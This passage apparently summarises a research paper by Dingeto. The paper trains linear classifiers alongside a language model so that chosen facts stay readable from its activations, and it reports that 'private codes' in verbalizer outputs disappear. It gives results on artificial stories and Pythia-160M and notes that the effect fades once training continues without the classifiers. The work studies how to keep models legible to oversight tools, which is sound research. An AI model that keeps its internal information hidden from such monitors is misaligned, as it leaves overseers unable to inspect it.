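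Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. Small linear classifiers are trained alongside it to predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to recover. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose only to about 0.45, although a probe could recover the facts reliably. The method protects only facts researchers choose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.
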